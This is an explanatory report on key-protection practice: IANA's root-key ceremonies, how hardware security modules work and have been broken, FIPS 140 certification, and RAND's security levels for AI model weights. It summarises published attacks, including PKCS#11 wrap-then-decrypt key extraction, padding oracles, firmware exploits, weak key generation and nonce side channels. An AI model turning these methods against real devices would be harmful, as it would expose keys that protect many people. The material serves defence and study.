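IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes the layout of the site and the steps of the ceremony. Nobody may be alone in the ceremony room. A cage that opens only from that room contains two safes. One holds the HSMs, and the other holds small locked boxes containing the smartcards that activate an HSM. Two people know the combination of the first safe, and two others know the combination of the second.

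Each site has seven crypto officers, members of the internet's technical community who don't work for ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign. Each officer keeps the metal key to one box, which opens only with both that key and a second one held by the ceremony administrator, a staff member. At least three officers must attend each ceremony.

The officers insert their smartcards into the HSM one at a time. IANA's public *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets the PIN to 11223344 for every card, so the protection comes from having the cards. The administrator then loads Verisign's request from a portable drive. Before the HSM signs anything, either a Verisign representative reads out the file's hash, in person or over speakerphone, or the software checks the file against Verisign's previous request. Adobe's HSM signed malware because nobody compared what the build server sent with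 what Adobe meant to release. IANA's HSM doesn't check what it signs either, but the ceremony includes that comparison.

The result is a signed list of keys for each of the nine ten-day slots in the coming quarter. Each signature lasts 21 days, so consecutive signatures overlap by 11 days. Verisign can publish them in turn without using the root key again. The participants then switch off the HSM and return everything to the safes in numbered, tamper-evident bags.

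Judging by the names of the log files from August, the signing runs started within 16 minutes of each other, about two hours into the ceremony. IANA broadcast the ceremony live and has published footage from three cameras, the annotated script, the logs and a copy of the signing computer's operating system. Outside witnesses can also attend.

### How many people it takes to misuse or lose the key

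Requiring any three of seven officers to activate a device is m-of-n control, with m = 3 and n = 7. A higher m makes collusion harder, but absences can then more easily block legitimate work.

IANA also uses m-of-n control for its backups. It encrypts them with another key and splits that key into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. The usual method of splitting a key uses points on a line or curve. Suppose the secret is 7 and two shares are enough to recover it. The owner draws a line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as y = 7 + 3x, and hands out points on it, such as (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and so reveal the 7, while a single point is consistent with every possible secret. For a threshold of five, the owner uses a curve that takes five points to determine. IANA's seven holders keep their shares in bank deposit boxes or similar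 places of their own choosing.

To misuse the key by the normal route, a group would need seven people: an administrator, an internal witness, a controller for each of the two safes, and three officers. They could have the HSM sign a list that includes their own key, then forge entries for any web address. To restore the key from a backup, they would need at least eight people: five share holders, an administrator, a witness, and a controller for the equipment safe.

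According to IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025), the chance that such a group exists is below one in a million if 5% of the trusted people are dishonest. The arithmetic is correct for a site with two people eligible for each of the four staff and controller roles. The chance that at least one of the two is dishonest is 9.75% for any one role and about one in 11,000 for all four. The chance that at least three of seven officers are dishonest is about one in 270. The chance of both is roughly one in three million.

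But this calculation treats each person's dishonesty as independent of everyone else's. A government that can pressure one employee can probably pressure several, and both sites are in the United States. If all the staff gave in, only the officers would remain as an obstacle, with a one in 270 chance that enough of them were dishonest.

Even that obstacle is partly procedural. If an officer loses a key, IANA forces the box open, and the smartcards inside all have the published PIN. In principle, an administrator, a witness and the two safe controllers could therefore drill the boxes open and use the cards without any officers. Hiding this would be much harder, because they would have to get around the cameras and access logs, and the officers would find their boxes damaged. Under IANA's policy, "undetected" theft or misuse is completely unacceptable, and much of the ceremony serves to make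 misuse visible.

The root key would be lost for good only if every HSM at both sites failed and the backups were also unusable. A site can hold a normal ceremony unless at least five of its seven officers are missing, and the other site has seven officers of its own. If three share holders lost their shares, the other four could not rebuild the backup key, but IANA could issue new shares as long as it had a working HSM.

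### A stuck safe and a pandemic

The failures so far have threatened IANA's access to the key more than the key's secrecy. In February 2020, IANA had to postpone a ceremony in El Segundo because one of the safes would not open. If a combination is lost, IANA's procedure is to force the safe open, check the contents in front of a witness and repair the lock. Verisign did not run out of signatures to publish during the delay, because IANA schedules each ceremony at least 33 days before the new quarter begins.

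In 2020, pandemic travel restrictions kept officers away all at once, and ICANN had to hold ceremonies with remote attendance only. An officer on a video link cannot turn a key in a lock, so somebody on site had to get at the smartcards instead. If each officer had a one-in-ten chance of missing a ceremony and absences were independent, five or more of the seven would be missing only about once in 5,700 ceremonies.

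IANA also changed its policy on 7 April 2020 so that it could sign further ahead in an emergency. Normally no signature may expire more than 180 days in the future. Under the exception, IANA can make signatures that expire later, but must store them securely and give them to Verisign only once they fall within the 180-day limit. Executives at both organisations have to approve. Signing ahead means people must meet less often, but IANA also has to guard the stock of valid signatures.

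### Replacing the root key

Resolvers have the public half of the root key built in, so IANA cannot switch to a new key immediately. It first publishes the new key beside the old one, in the list that the old key signs. Resolvers that follow the automatic procedure begin to trust the new key after seeing it there for 30 days. The wait is a safeguard, because a thief with the old key would have to keep showing resolvers a false key for a month without anyone intervening.

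The first replacement slipped from 2017 to 2018 because the data on resolvers' readiness were too noisy. The second was meant for 2021, according to slides from NOG.FI, the Finnish network operators' group, but the pandemic delayed the preparations. IANA generated a new key in April 2023, then abandoned it because the manufacturer was discontinuing that model of HSM. A year later, IANA generated KSK-2024 on new devices.

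KSK-2024 took over on 11 October 2026. In August IANA had also signed fallback lists in case it needed to postpone or reverse the change, but it did not need them. *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), from Japan's domain registry JPRS, says ICANN announced on 15 October that the switch had gone as planned, though it had reports of some affected systems and was still assessing them. More than 95% of the resolvers that report such data had adopted the new key by July.

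The old root key is no longer used, but it could still do harm because resolvers will trust it until it is revoked. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives 11 January 2027 as the revocation date. IANA hopes to replace the root key every three years. The next replacement may also change the signature algorithm, since ICANN's *Proposal for Root Zone KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026) discusses a move from RSA to ECDSA. ICANN made that proposal in February, before Google announced that Chrome would stop accepting CA keys of one common ECDSA type, so ICANN may need to reconsider the choice.

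A theft would leave no time for a two-year introduction. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) calls for an interim key within 48 hours and a permanent one at a ceremony within 90 days. If IANA lost the key instead, it could not use the old key to sign that key's revocation or introduce a successor, so resolver operators would have to install the new key by hand, with at least 30 days' notice. That notice and the two days to make the interim key add up to 32 days, one day less than the 33 days of signatures that Verisign is sure to have left.

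### Rules for certificate authorities

Certificate authorities hold similar ceremonies for their root keys. The CA/Browser Forum's rules require them to keep root systems offline and to follow a script when creating each root key, with an auditor watching or a camera recording. At least two trusted people must take part in backing up or restoring a key, and a root may sign a certificate only when an authorised person gives a direct command. Many organisations require more than two people. Encryption Consulting, which sells advice on the subject, says companies commonly require three of five or three of seven designated people for their internal roots.

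The offline rule doesn't cover the intermediate keys that issue certificates all day. An intruder who reached the machines connected to an intermediate key could still misuse the key much as DigiNotar's intruder did.

### Copying, moving and storing weights

An AI developer can hold a ceremony for every new copy of the weights, though not for every prompt. Copies and transfers are much rarer, and happen when the developer opens a data centre, supplies a cloud host or restores a backup. It could require approval from three of seven people in different teams, each of whom confirms the file's hash and destination. An intruder with one administrator's password, of the kind RSA's intruders collected, could not then order a transfer. The machines have to enforce the rule, because if an engineer can copy the file directly from a server, the approvals are as easy to bypass as DigiNotar's were.

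Keeping records takes little effort by comparison. IANA keeps its audit records on site for at least a year and then in an archive for at least ten more. It also checks every year that each share holder still has the share. A developer could similarly check every year on each copy of its weights, including those held by partners.

Offline storage suits models that are out of service best. Their weights are far too large for a smartcard, but the decryption key fits on one. A developer can encrypt a retired model, store the disks offline at two sites and split the key among seven people, so that a thief would need a disk and five of the seven shares. IANA destroys its retired root keys because nobody has a use for them, but a developer may want an old model again for research.

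Transport is riskier for weights than for keys. IANA doesn't put a new root key into service until the backups have reached both sites. If a courier loses track of a package, IANA treats the key as compromised and never uses it. This causes little disruption because no resolver trusts the key yet. A developer that loses a disk of weights can't protect itself by cancelling the model's release, because the weights would still work. The developer therefore has to encrypt the disk and send the decryption key separately.

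These precautions work for the root key because IANA needs it only a few times a year. One signature from it lets Verisign sign with its own key for the next few weeks, so the root key can stay in its safe. A model in service answers prompts around the clock, and no comparable substitute lets its weights stay offline. A smaller model trained on the original's answers can take over some of the work, but the closer it comes to the original's abilities, the more it is worth stealing.

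## Non-exportable keys: how hardware security modules work and how they have failed

IANA's root-key HSM spends most of the year in a safe, but most HSMs run continuously and are connected to a network, because CAs, banks and cloud companies need signatures at all hours. Their owners rely on the device itself to protect the key both from an intruder who can send it commands and from a thief who takes it to a laboratory.

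### Inside the device

An HSM is a small computer in a protective case. A typical model has an ordinary processor, extra circuits that speed up encryption and a hardware source of random numbers, and it runs a stripped-down version of Linux.

When a CA's server needs a signature on a new certificate, it logs in to the HSM and sends the certificate's 32-byte hash and the label of the key to use. The HSM computes the signature and returns it. For a 2,048-bit RSA key, the signature is 256 bytes long. The server never handles the key, so an intruder can't copy it from the server's memory.

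The HSM also generates the key, using its own random numbers, so that no earlier copy exists on someone's laptop. But if the HSM held the only copy, the owner would lose the key if the device failed. To make a backup, the HSM encrypts (or "wraps") the key with another key and releases the result. Only an HSM that holds the same wrapping key can use the backup.

The IBM 4758, the leading device of this kind in the early 2000s, wrapped keys for everyday use too. *A Note on EMV Secure Messaging in the IBM 4758 CCA* (Adida, Bond and colleagues, 2005) explains that a bank could keep these keys in unsafe memory because the 4758 had encrypted them under a master key. A program then sent the wrapped key back to the device with each request. A non-exportable key may therefore leave the device, but only in encrypted form.

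HSMs also give different users different powers. An administrator may be able to change settings but not sign, while a server's account can sign but not make backups. The most sensitive operations may require several smartcards at once, as they do at IANA.

Makers use tamper response to protect the modules from thieves with drills. In a modern device, a mesh of fine conductors surrounds the circuits, and the device erases its keys if someone breaks the mesh. The idea is older than electronics, since some mechanical cipher machines lost their key settings when anyone opened the case. According to Anderson's *Security Engineering*, the 4758 was the first commercial product to reach the highest grade of tamper resistance that the US government then set.

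This design rests on three assumptions. The permitted commands must not reveal a key, in any sequence. The firmware, the software built into the device, must have no flaw that lets an attacker take over the device. The chips must not reveal information about keys through their timing, their electrical emissions, or a pattern in the keys they generate. Researchers have found each assumption to be false in some devices.

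### Commands that reveal a key

An attacker can break some devices using only valid commands. *API-Level Attacks on Embedded Systems* (Bond and Anderson, 2001) described a family of such attacks on the processors used for cash machines, pay-TV and prepayment meters. Each command is harmless by itself, but issuing them in an order the designer did not foresee produces a result the designer meant to forbid.

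Clulow showed how easily this can happen in *On the Security of PKCS #11*. PKCS #11 is a standard set of commands that many manufacturers have adopted for their devices. Say a device holds a payment key that must never leave unencrypted, and a second key that may both wrap other keys and decrypt messages. An intruder asks the device to wrap the payment key with the second key, as if for a backup, then sends back the result as an ordinary encrypted message. The device decrypts it and returns the payment key in readable form. The attack takes two commands and requires no equipment, only control of a program that may use both keys.

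Forbidding any key from having both roles at once was not enough, because the standard let users switch a key's roles on and off. An intruder could use one role, change the setting and then use the other. On some devices an intruder could also export a wrapped key and import it again with different permissions. A sound repair has to tie the permissions to the wrapped key so that nobody can alter them between export and import. *How to wrap it up* (Dax, Künnemann and colleagues, 2019) proposes such a scheme for PKCS #11 and verifies it formally. OASIS, which maintains the standard, has not adopted an earlier suggestion for secure wrapping, so security still depends heavily on which commands the manufacturer and the owner disable.

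Disabling commands offers limited protection, because a single remaining command can leak a key. *Efficient Padding Oracle Attacks* (2012) describes an attack that needs only the command that imports wrapped keys. The attacker submits altered versions of a wrapped key, and the device decrypts each one and returns an error if its format is wrong. Each error gives the attacker a little information about the encrypted content, and after enough attempts the attacker can work out all of it. Encryption that detects any alteration prevents this, because the device then rejects every altered version for the same reason.

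The attack on the banks' 4758 took more work. Bond had already proposed one in theory, but it did not account for the audits and intrusion alarms that would expose an attacker who took too long at a bank. Clayton and Bond describe a practical version in *Experience Using a Low-Cost FPGA Design to Crack DES Keys*. An insider with the right permissions could collect the necessary data from the device in one ten-minute session and would then have a few days to find the key.

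The 4758 relied on DES, an old cipher with about 72 quadrillion possible keys, too many for a cheap machine to try in a few days. But an attacker can shorten the search by having the device encrypt the same text under 16,384 different keys. The attacker can then compare each guess with all 16,384 results at once, and on average will find one of the keys after a 16,384th of the work. Clayton and Bond ran this search on a $995 circuit board that tested keys 20 times as fast as an ordinary PC of the time.

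The device's software also failed to bind the parts of its longer "triple" DES keys securely together, one of the flaws listed in the slides for Bond and Clayton's talk. Outside the device, banks split each top-level key into parts and sent them by separate couriers to different security officers, so that nobody would hold the whole key. The attack made those precautions useless because it extracted the key from the device after the officers had combined the parts.

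IBM fixed some of the bugs, and Anderson writes that a later IBM flagship was otherwise not hugely different from the 4758. But IBM also kept adding commands. Adida and colleagues found that two recent additions in version 2.5 of the banking software exposed secret keys and customers' PINs in readable form. A manufacturer has to check each new command in combination with all the others, and the number of combinations grows much faster than the number of commands.

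### Flaws in the firmware

In 2019 a team from Ledger, a French company that makes devices for storing cryptocurrency, showed that an attacker could extract every secret from a commercial HSM over a network connection. The team found 14 vulnerabilities in one model during a security audit (*Everybody be Cool, This is a Robbery!*, 2019).

*Hacking Hardware Security Modules* (Schneier, 2019) reproduces an outline of the work. The team used the manufacturer's development kit, which customers need to write their own programs for the HSM, to look around inside a test device. It then sent the command software large amounts of malformed input to find places where overlong data would overwrite the device's memory. Some of these errors let the team override the access rules, install firmware that the manufacturer had not signed, and have that firmware output all the keys. The team did this without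 buying secrets or opening the device's case.

An attacker could use the flaws without the development kit. They would need only a computer that could send commands to the HSM, and some of the attacks would not even require a login. Finding the flaws took expert work, but anyone with the finished attack program could have reused it against every HSM of that model. The HSM also had no second barrier inside, since, as Ledger explains, code running in it could read all of its secrets.

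The manufacturer fixed the vulnerabilities with Ledger's help. But an update does not remove a backdoor that an attacker has already installed through them, so an owner who suspected an earlier attack would have had to replace both the device and the keys. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU institutions, did not know who made the HSM. Surdhar (2019), in *Entrust response to SSTIC HSM security vulnerability*, a notice from a rival manufacturer, points out that Thales/Gemalto had disclosed working with Ledger, which strongly suggests, but does not prove, that the HSM was theirs. CERT-EU noted that cloud companies such as Google and Amazon also use HSMs to manage their customers' keys, so a flaw in one model can affect organisations that have never bought an HSM.

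A more recent extraction involved an eSIM chip, which is soldered into a phone and downloads the data that used to come on a plastic SIM card. Each chip proves that it is genuine with a private key and a certificate. The mobile operator encrypts the subscriber's secrets for that chip, assuming the chip will never reveal them. Security Explorations' *eSIM security* describes how researchers extracted the private key from a certified chip made by Kigen. With this one key they downloaded subscriber profiles in readable form from AT&T, Vodafone, China Mobile and several other operators. The profiles contain the kind of secrets GCHQ had collected from intercepted e-mail 15 years earlier.

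Accounts differ on how much access this attack requires. According to The Hacker News (2025), Kigen said that an attacker must have physical access to the chip and use publicly known keys to install a malicious program. But the researchers also simulated an installation over the air. The mobile industry's association responded with a new version of its specification that restricts the test profile used to install the program.

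An attacker can break into an HSM's outer casing without reaching the keys, as testers did with Entrust's nShield in 2025. According to MITRE's *CVE-2025-59693* (2025), someone with physical access to the device could get past the tamper label, open the chassis without leaving evidence and connect to a debugging port. Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025) states that the testers did not reach the inner module that holds the keys, and offers a software update. The inner module gave the keys a second layer of protection, but an owner who checked the label would have seen no sign that the chassis had been opened.

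Outsiders can look for firmware flaws more easily if the manufacturer publishes its designs. Microsoft has begun to do this for the HSM chip it builds into its servers, as Russinovich and Dighe (2026) announced in *Open-source Integrated HSM for hardware security*. Attackers can read the designs too, so the benefit depends on whether any defenders examine them carefully and how quickly Microsoft fixes the flaws they find.

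Some manufacturers also let owners install their own firmware, which can examine each request before the HSM carries it out. A standard HSM carries out any request from a caller with the right password, as DigiNotar's did for its intruder. A company that holds cryptocurrency for banks might use custom firmware to refuse unusually large payments. *Hardening HSMs for Banking-Grade Crypto Wallets* (Aumasson and Majeri, 2024) draws on seven years of running three HSM models at such a company. Custom firmware also adds risk, because it can introduce bugs inside the HSM.

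### Predictable keys and leaking chips

An attacker who can compute a signing key from the matching public key does not need access to the device. In 2017 researchers at CRoCS, a cryptography centre at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic, found that this was possible for millions of RSA keys from chips made by the German company Infineon.

An RSA key starts with two large primes, which the device should choose at random. Infineon's software took a shortcut and generated only primes that leave one of a limited set of remainders when divided by a fixed number. An attacker can guess the remainder and then use a known mathematical method to recover the rest of the prime. For a 2,048-bit key, this leaves about 17 billion guesses, each taking a fraction of a second.

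CRoCS's *ROCA* says the flaw affected chips made as early as 2012. According to Ars Technica's *Flaw crippling millions of crypto keys is worse than first disclosed* (2017), the researchers first estimated that breaking a 1,024-bit key on rented computers would take 25 minutes and cost $38, while a 2,048-bit key would take nine days and cost $20,000. Cybernetica's *Solving the Estonian ID-card Case* estimates that breaking the larger key would take about 140 years on a single processor and use about $1,000 of electricity. Others soon improved the attack, though reports of the gain range from 5% to more than tenfold.

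Manufacturers released new software, but keys that a chip had already generated stayed weak until somebody replaced them. Estonia had built its public services around ID cards with these chips. Cybernetica, an Estonian technology company, argued that switching off all the cards would have severely damaged the whole country, because some services accepted nothing else. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) records that the government decided to update 760,000 cards instead. Researchers had published evidence in August 2016 that Infineon's keys were visibly non-random, so other people had at least a year to find the attack and keep it secret.

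The eMudhra case of October 2026 was much cruder. eMudhra, an Indian CA, had eight intermediate CA keys on a 384-bit elliptic curve. The public key on such a curve is a fixed starting point added to itself a secret number of times. The secret should be a random number of up to 384 bits, or 48 bytes. eMudhra's secrets had only one random byte, so anyone could compute the public keys for the 256 or fewer candidates and compare them with those in the certificates. Otto (2026) reports in *eMudhra kills its certificate business after researchers cracked its private keys* that one of the secrets was the number 4 and that the researchers needed less than a second to crack the keys.

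eMudhra said it had generated the keys in a certified HSM at a public ceremony in April 2025. According to OpenNET's *Проблемные корневые сертификаты eMudhra были сгенерированы в HSM и прошли независимый аудит* (2026), the company's explanation was that a fault during wrapping or unwrapping had created a second set of keys, almost all zeros, beside the good ones, and that the weak set had ended up in the certificates. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) attributes the second set to a script error. Both accounts could be true if the script sent the wrong wrapping commands, but eMudhra had not yet established the cause.

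The keys passed an independent audit. The HSM's secrecy helped hide the mistake, since nobody could look at a key and see that it was 4. Witnesses to the ceremony could confirm that staff had followed the script, but not that the device held a strong key. Checking the public keys against a short list of weak ones would have caught the error.

By the time anyone did, the certificates had been public for about 18 months, according to iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens*, which also reports that eight more CAs were revoked. Firefox, Apple and Chrome blocked the first eight, and eMudhra left the global website certificate business (Greig, 2026, *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident*).

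A chip can also leak a perfectly random key while it signs. For each elliptic-curve signature, the device picks a fresh random number k and combines it with the signing key d, the message's hash z and a public number r. The signature s satisfies s × k = z + d × r, where both sides are remainders after division by a fixed number. In a toy example, the fixed number is 23, d is 7, z is 5, r is 3 and k is 4. The right side is 26, which leaves a remainder of 3. The signature is 18, because 18 × 4 is 72, which also leaves 3. Someone who learns that k was 4 can multiply it by the signature to get the same remainder, 3, then subtract 5 to get −2, which is equivalent to 21, and divide by 3 to get the signing key, 7.

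Attackers rarely learn all of k, but partial knowledge of many values of k is enough. *TPM-FAIL*, published in 2019, measured signing times on TPMs, the chips or processor firmware that hold keys in ordinary PCs. Some TPMs signed slightly faster when k was small. After about 1,300 signatures from Intel's version, the researchers could compute the key in under two minutes. A certified chip from STMicroelectronics took fewer than 40,000 signatures. Most of the attacks required running a program on the same machine, but the team also recovered a key from a remote access server over a fast network in about five hours. Intel updated its firmware, and STMicroelectronics produced a new version that resisted the attack in the researchers' tests.

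In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) found a similar leak in Infineon's software, this time through the chip's electromagnetic emissions. He demonstrated it on the YubiKey 5, a small device that people plug into a computer to log in. The attacker needs the device in hand, expensive equipment, custom software and technical skill, so Roche's company, NinjaLab, advised people to keep using their YubiKeys. Kondziela (2025) recounts in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks* that in late 2024 somebody asked the security firm NCC Group to duplicate the attack, so there was at least some practical interest in it.

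The same Infineon software was in a small commercial HSM, the YubiHSM 2. Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) lists versions before 2.4.0 as affected. Owners of older YubiKeys had to buy new ones to get rid of the flaw, because nobody can update a YubiKey's firmware after manufacture. That restriction also keeps attackers from installing their own firmware, as Ledger's team did, so the manufacturer had to choose between being able to fix flaws and blocking that kind of attack.

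Some physical attacks target the rules for using a key instead of the key itself. A TPM normally stops accepting PINs after several wrong guesses. *New Attack Bypasses TPM Lockout to Crack Windows Hello and BitLocker PINs* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes an attack on AMD and some Intel PCs that removes this limit, letting a thief who has the computer find the PIN in days instead of years. Using a long password instead of a short PIN would still slow the thief down.

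If the cryptographic method behind a key is broken, the key is no safer in the best HSM than in an ordinary file. In early December 2026 the US National Security Agency urged operators of sensitive systems to move to post-quantum cryptography faster, after AI companies told the government about cryptographic weaknesses they had found. Nobody has said publicly which methods are affected. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) cites the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda's conclusion that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people believed. YubiKeys, TPMs and phones commonly use one of these curves.

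### Laboratory attacks and thefts in the field

Researchers have extracted keys from bank processors, a network HSM, PC chips, login devices and eSIMs. But thieves have mostly taken secrets from ordinary machines, as at RSA and Bit9, or used the victim's HSM to sign things, as at DigiNotar and Adobe.

Two recent incidents follow the same pattern. Keystone, which makes cryptocurrency hardware wallets, used a secret key to let buyers check that a wallet was genuine. Hackers got the key by breaking into the company's website, and counterfeit wallets could then pass the check. Keystone decided to destroy 18,835 devices, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026). In the second incident, thieves took credentials from the system that builds new versions of HashiCorp's software, which many companies use to run their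 servers and store their passwords. Aikido's *Stolen HashiCorp release keys put Terraform and Vault users at risk* warned that the thieves might be able to sign and publish releases in HashiCorp's name, though nobody had found a malicious one.

This does not show that HSMs are nearly impossible to break. Researchers publish their successes, but a state that had extracted a key from an HSM would keep the method secret so that it could use it again. The victim might not notice the theft or, like Microsoft, might never find out how the thief got the key. eMudhra found no evidence that anyone had misused its weak keys, but an attacker could have computed them from public certificates without access to the company's systems. Any forged certificates might have turned up in the public certificate logs or in a victim's possession, but not in eMudhra's own records.

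The laboratory record is biased too, because researchers pick devices they can afford and attacks that will make a good talk, and they seldom report the months they spent on devices they couldn't break. Several of the attacks would also be hard to use against a data centre. EUCLEAK requires someone to take the device away or work beside it with special equipment, and the 4758 attack needed a bank insider. The Ledger attack worries HSM owners more because an intruder on a connected server could have carried it out remotely.

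The two records probably differ because thieves choose the easiest method, as GCHQ did when it collected SIM keys from e-mails. If so, the field record shows that HSMs are usually harder to break into than the systems around them, which is a good reason to use them. It is much weaker evidence of how well HSMs would resist attack once an owner had secured everything else, or against a state willing to pay for months of laboratory work to get one particular key.

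Owners can prepare for that by not depending on a single product. ROCA and EUCLEAK both came from one company's chip software, which was in devices sold under many brand names, so an organisation using two brands might still have had the same flaw in both. Splitting a key between HSMs with different chips and firmware would force an attacker to break both, but it would also make signing slower and backups more complicated.

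An AI developer can already use an ordinary HSM to protect the key that decrypts its stored weights. But the servers that run the model must request decryption each time they load the weights, and an intruder who takes over one of those servers can make the same request. The intruder would then get the weights themselves, whereas such a request at Adobe produced only a signature.

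## Graded security: the FIPS 140 levels and their counterparts for model weights

Most buyers of an HSM could not repeat Ledger's attack on it or measure its chip's emissions, so they rely on a certificate. The best-known certificates follow FIPS 140, a US government standard for devices and software that handle cryptographic keys. The standard has four levels, and a bank can require "Level 3" in a contract without knowing how the device works.

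RAND has a five-level scale for the security of model weights, SL1 to SL5, which companies and journalists have started to cite much as people cite the FIPS 140 levels. But no laboratory tests AI companies against RAND's levels or issues certificates for them.

### The four levels of FIPS 140

FIPS 140 applies to a "cryptographic module", which can be a chip, a circuit board, a whole device or a piece of software. The manufacturer defines a boundary around the module, and the certificate covers only what is inside it.

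Level 1 requires government-approved algorithms but no physical protection beyond that of ordinary commercial components, so software can meet it. OpenSSL, a free library that encrypts traffic for a large share of the world's websites, has a module certified at this level.

Level 2 adds seals or coatings that show when someone has tampered with the module, and it requires users to log in under a role such as administrator. Yubico sells a FIPS series of its YubiKeys with an overall Level 2 rating.

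A Level 3 module must resist tampering as well as show signs of it. If it has a removable cover, it must erase its keys when someone opens the cover. It must also identify each user individually. Entrust's nShield 5s, an HSM on a circuit board, is rated Level 3.

Level 4 requires a protective envelope that detects attempts to get in from any direction. The module must also withstand abnormal temperatures and voltages, which attackers use to make chips malfunction. The IBM 4758, whose banking software Bond and Clayton attacked, was certified at this level.

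A laboratory grades each area of a module's security separately, and the lowest grade becomes the overall level. *nShield 5s Hardware Security Module*, the security policy published with that product's certificate, lists a 3 in nine areas and "N/A" in three. One of the three is non-invasive security, or resistance to side channels such as the electromagnetic leak in EUCLEAK. The overall "Level 3" therefore doesn't indicate whether someone could read the key from the device's emissions.

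### Laboratories, queues and the 2026 deadline

To get a certificate, a manufacturer hires an accredited private laboratory. The laboratory runs the module's algorithms on inputs with known answers, reads the design documents and source code, and tests the physical protections. It sends its report to a joint office of NIST and Canada's cyber security agency, which asks questions and eventually issues the certificate.

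FIPS 140 validation takes a long time. Apricorn's Aegis Secure Key 3.0, an encrypted USB drive, joined the public list of modules under test in November 2024 and was still there at least eleven months later. Government review follows testing, and in recent years the wait for it has often exceeded a year. In 2024 NIST began issuing two-year interim certificates to reduce the backlog.

The backlog coincided with the move from FIPS 140-2, which dated from 2001, to FIPS 140-3, which NIST approved in March 2019. The new version adopts an international standard and adds the area for side channels, though NIST had not approved any tests for that area when the first modules were validated. Under NIST's timetable, the remaining 140-2 certificates lost their active status on 21 September 2026. Agencies can keep the older modules in existing systems but should not choose them for new ones.

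Manufacturers accept the delays because the US government is a very large customer. Federal agencies must use certified modules when they encrypt sensitive information, and since 2002 they have had no legal power to waive the rule. NIST treats data encrypted by an uncertified module as unencrypted. Other organisations then adopted the FIPS levels instead of inventing their own. The CA/Browser Forum, for example, accepts Level 3 modules for CAs' keys and Level 2 modules for software publishers' keys.

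### What a certificate proves

According to an early survey of the programme, testing laboratories had found security flaws in about half of the modules and about a quarter of the algorithm implementations they examined. Manufacturers had to correct these flaws before they could get a certificate.

A product can be insecure even if it contains a certified module. In January 2010, the German security firm SySS showed how to open encrypted USB drives from Kingston, SanDisk and Verbatim that had Level 2 certificates. A program on the user's computer checked the password and, if it was right, sent the drive an unlocking message, which was the same for every password and every drive. SySS wrote a small tool that made the program send this message whatever the user typed. NIST replied, correctly, that the fault appeared to be in the program, which was outside the certified module, but government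 files on a lost drive were still exposed.

The boundary matters in the same way for the 4758. Its Level 4 certificate covered the hardware and the basic software that loads other programs. The attack used the commands of IBM's banking software, which ran on top of these and was outside that boundary.

Yubico's mistake in 2019 was inside the boundary. FIPS 140 requires a device to test itself when it powers up. In one version of the FIPS-series YubiKeys, these tests left predictable data in the memory from which the device took its first random numbers. Up to 80 of the 256 bits of the secret number k in an elliptic-curve signature could be predictable, so an attacker who collected several such signatures might compute the signing key. Yubico found the flaw itself and replaced the devices. The ordinary, uncertified YubiKeys did not have the flaw.

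The most serious doubts concern Dual_EC, a government-approved random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006 with help from the NSA. It used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. In each round it computed a temporary number r from its secret state, released most of r × Q as its random output, and used r × P to make its next state.

In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose the points P and Q for Dual_EC could predict its output if they knew a number e such that P = e × Q. Multiplying one output, r × Q, by e gives r × P, which reveals the generator's next state and therefore every later output. The generator held back 16 bits of each output, but a computer can try all 65,536 possibilities very quickly. Nobody has proved publicly that the NSA knew e. In 2013 the press reported, based on Snowden's documents, that the agency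 had planted a weakness in the standard. NIST then advised against using Dual_EC and later withdrew it.

A laboratory could not have caught this, because its job was to check that a module computed Dual_EC as the standard described, and laboratories sometimes failed to do even that. In December 2013, OpenSSL's developers disclosed that a bug stopped the Dual_EC code in their certified module from working at all outside the tests, so evidently nobody had tried to use it.

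### Certified code and security fixes

OpenSSL's developers decided not to fix the bug, partly because changing certified code was slow and expensive, a common complaint among critics of FIPS 140. A certificate applies only to particular versions of a module, so a manufacturer that fixes a flaw must get the new version certified. Until then, customers who must use certified modules may have to choose between breaking that rule and running software with a known flaw.

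Defenders reply that a fix can introduce new errors, as Yubico's self-tests did, and that cryptographic code should be checked again before anyone relies on it. The programme also has a faster route for security fixes, and manufacturers can keep the boundary small so most of a product can change without revalidation.

The Heartbleed bug of 2014 let strangers read pieces of a web server's memory, sometimes including its signing key. The faulty code was in OpenSSL but outside its FIPS 140-certified module, so the developers could release a fix without waiting for approval. For the same reason, the module's certification had not protected servers from the bug.

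The complaint has had some effect. In 2025 FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US agencies, adopted a policy that lets companies use patched versions of certified modules before the new certificates arrive. This seems right when attackers already know about a flaw, because the old certificate then covers a version that nobody should be running.

### RAND's five levels

FIPS 140 grades a module by its features, whereas RAND defines each level by an attacker and works out what a whole company would need to stop that attacker from stealing its weights. Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it.

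| Level | Attackers the company can probably stop | Examples of what the level adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
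| SL4 | Leading state hackers in their standard operations | Confidential computing, hardware limits on output; four layers |
| SL5 | The most capable states in their top-priority operations | Storage on a completely isolated network; eight layers |

To decide which measures each security level needs, RAND listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Experts scored from 1 to 5 how feasible each method would be for each class of attacker. A measure against a method generally belongs to the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for that method. For example, eight methods were probably infeasible for any attackers weaker than those at SL4, so a company aiming for SL3 need not prepare for them.

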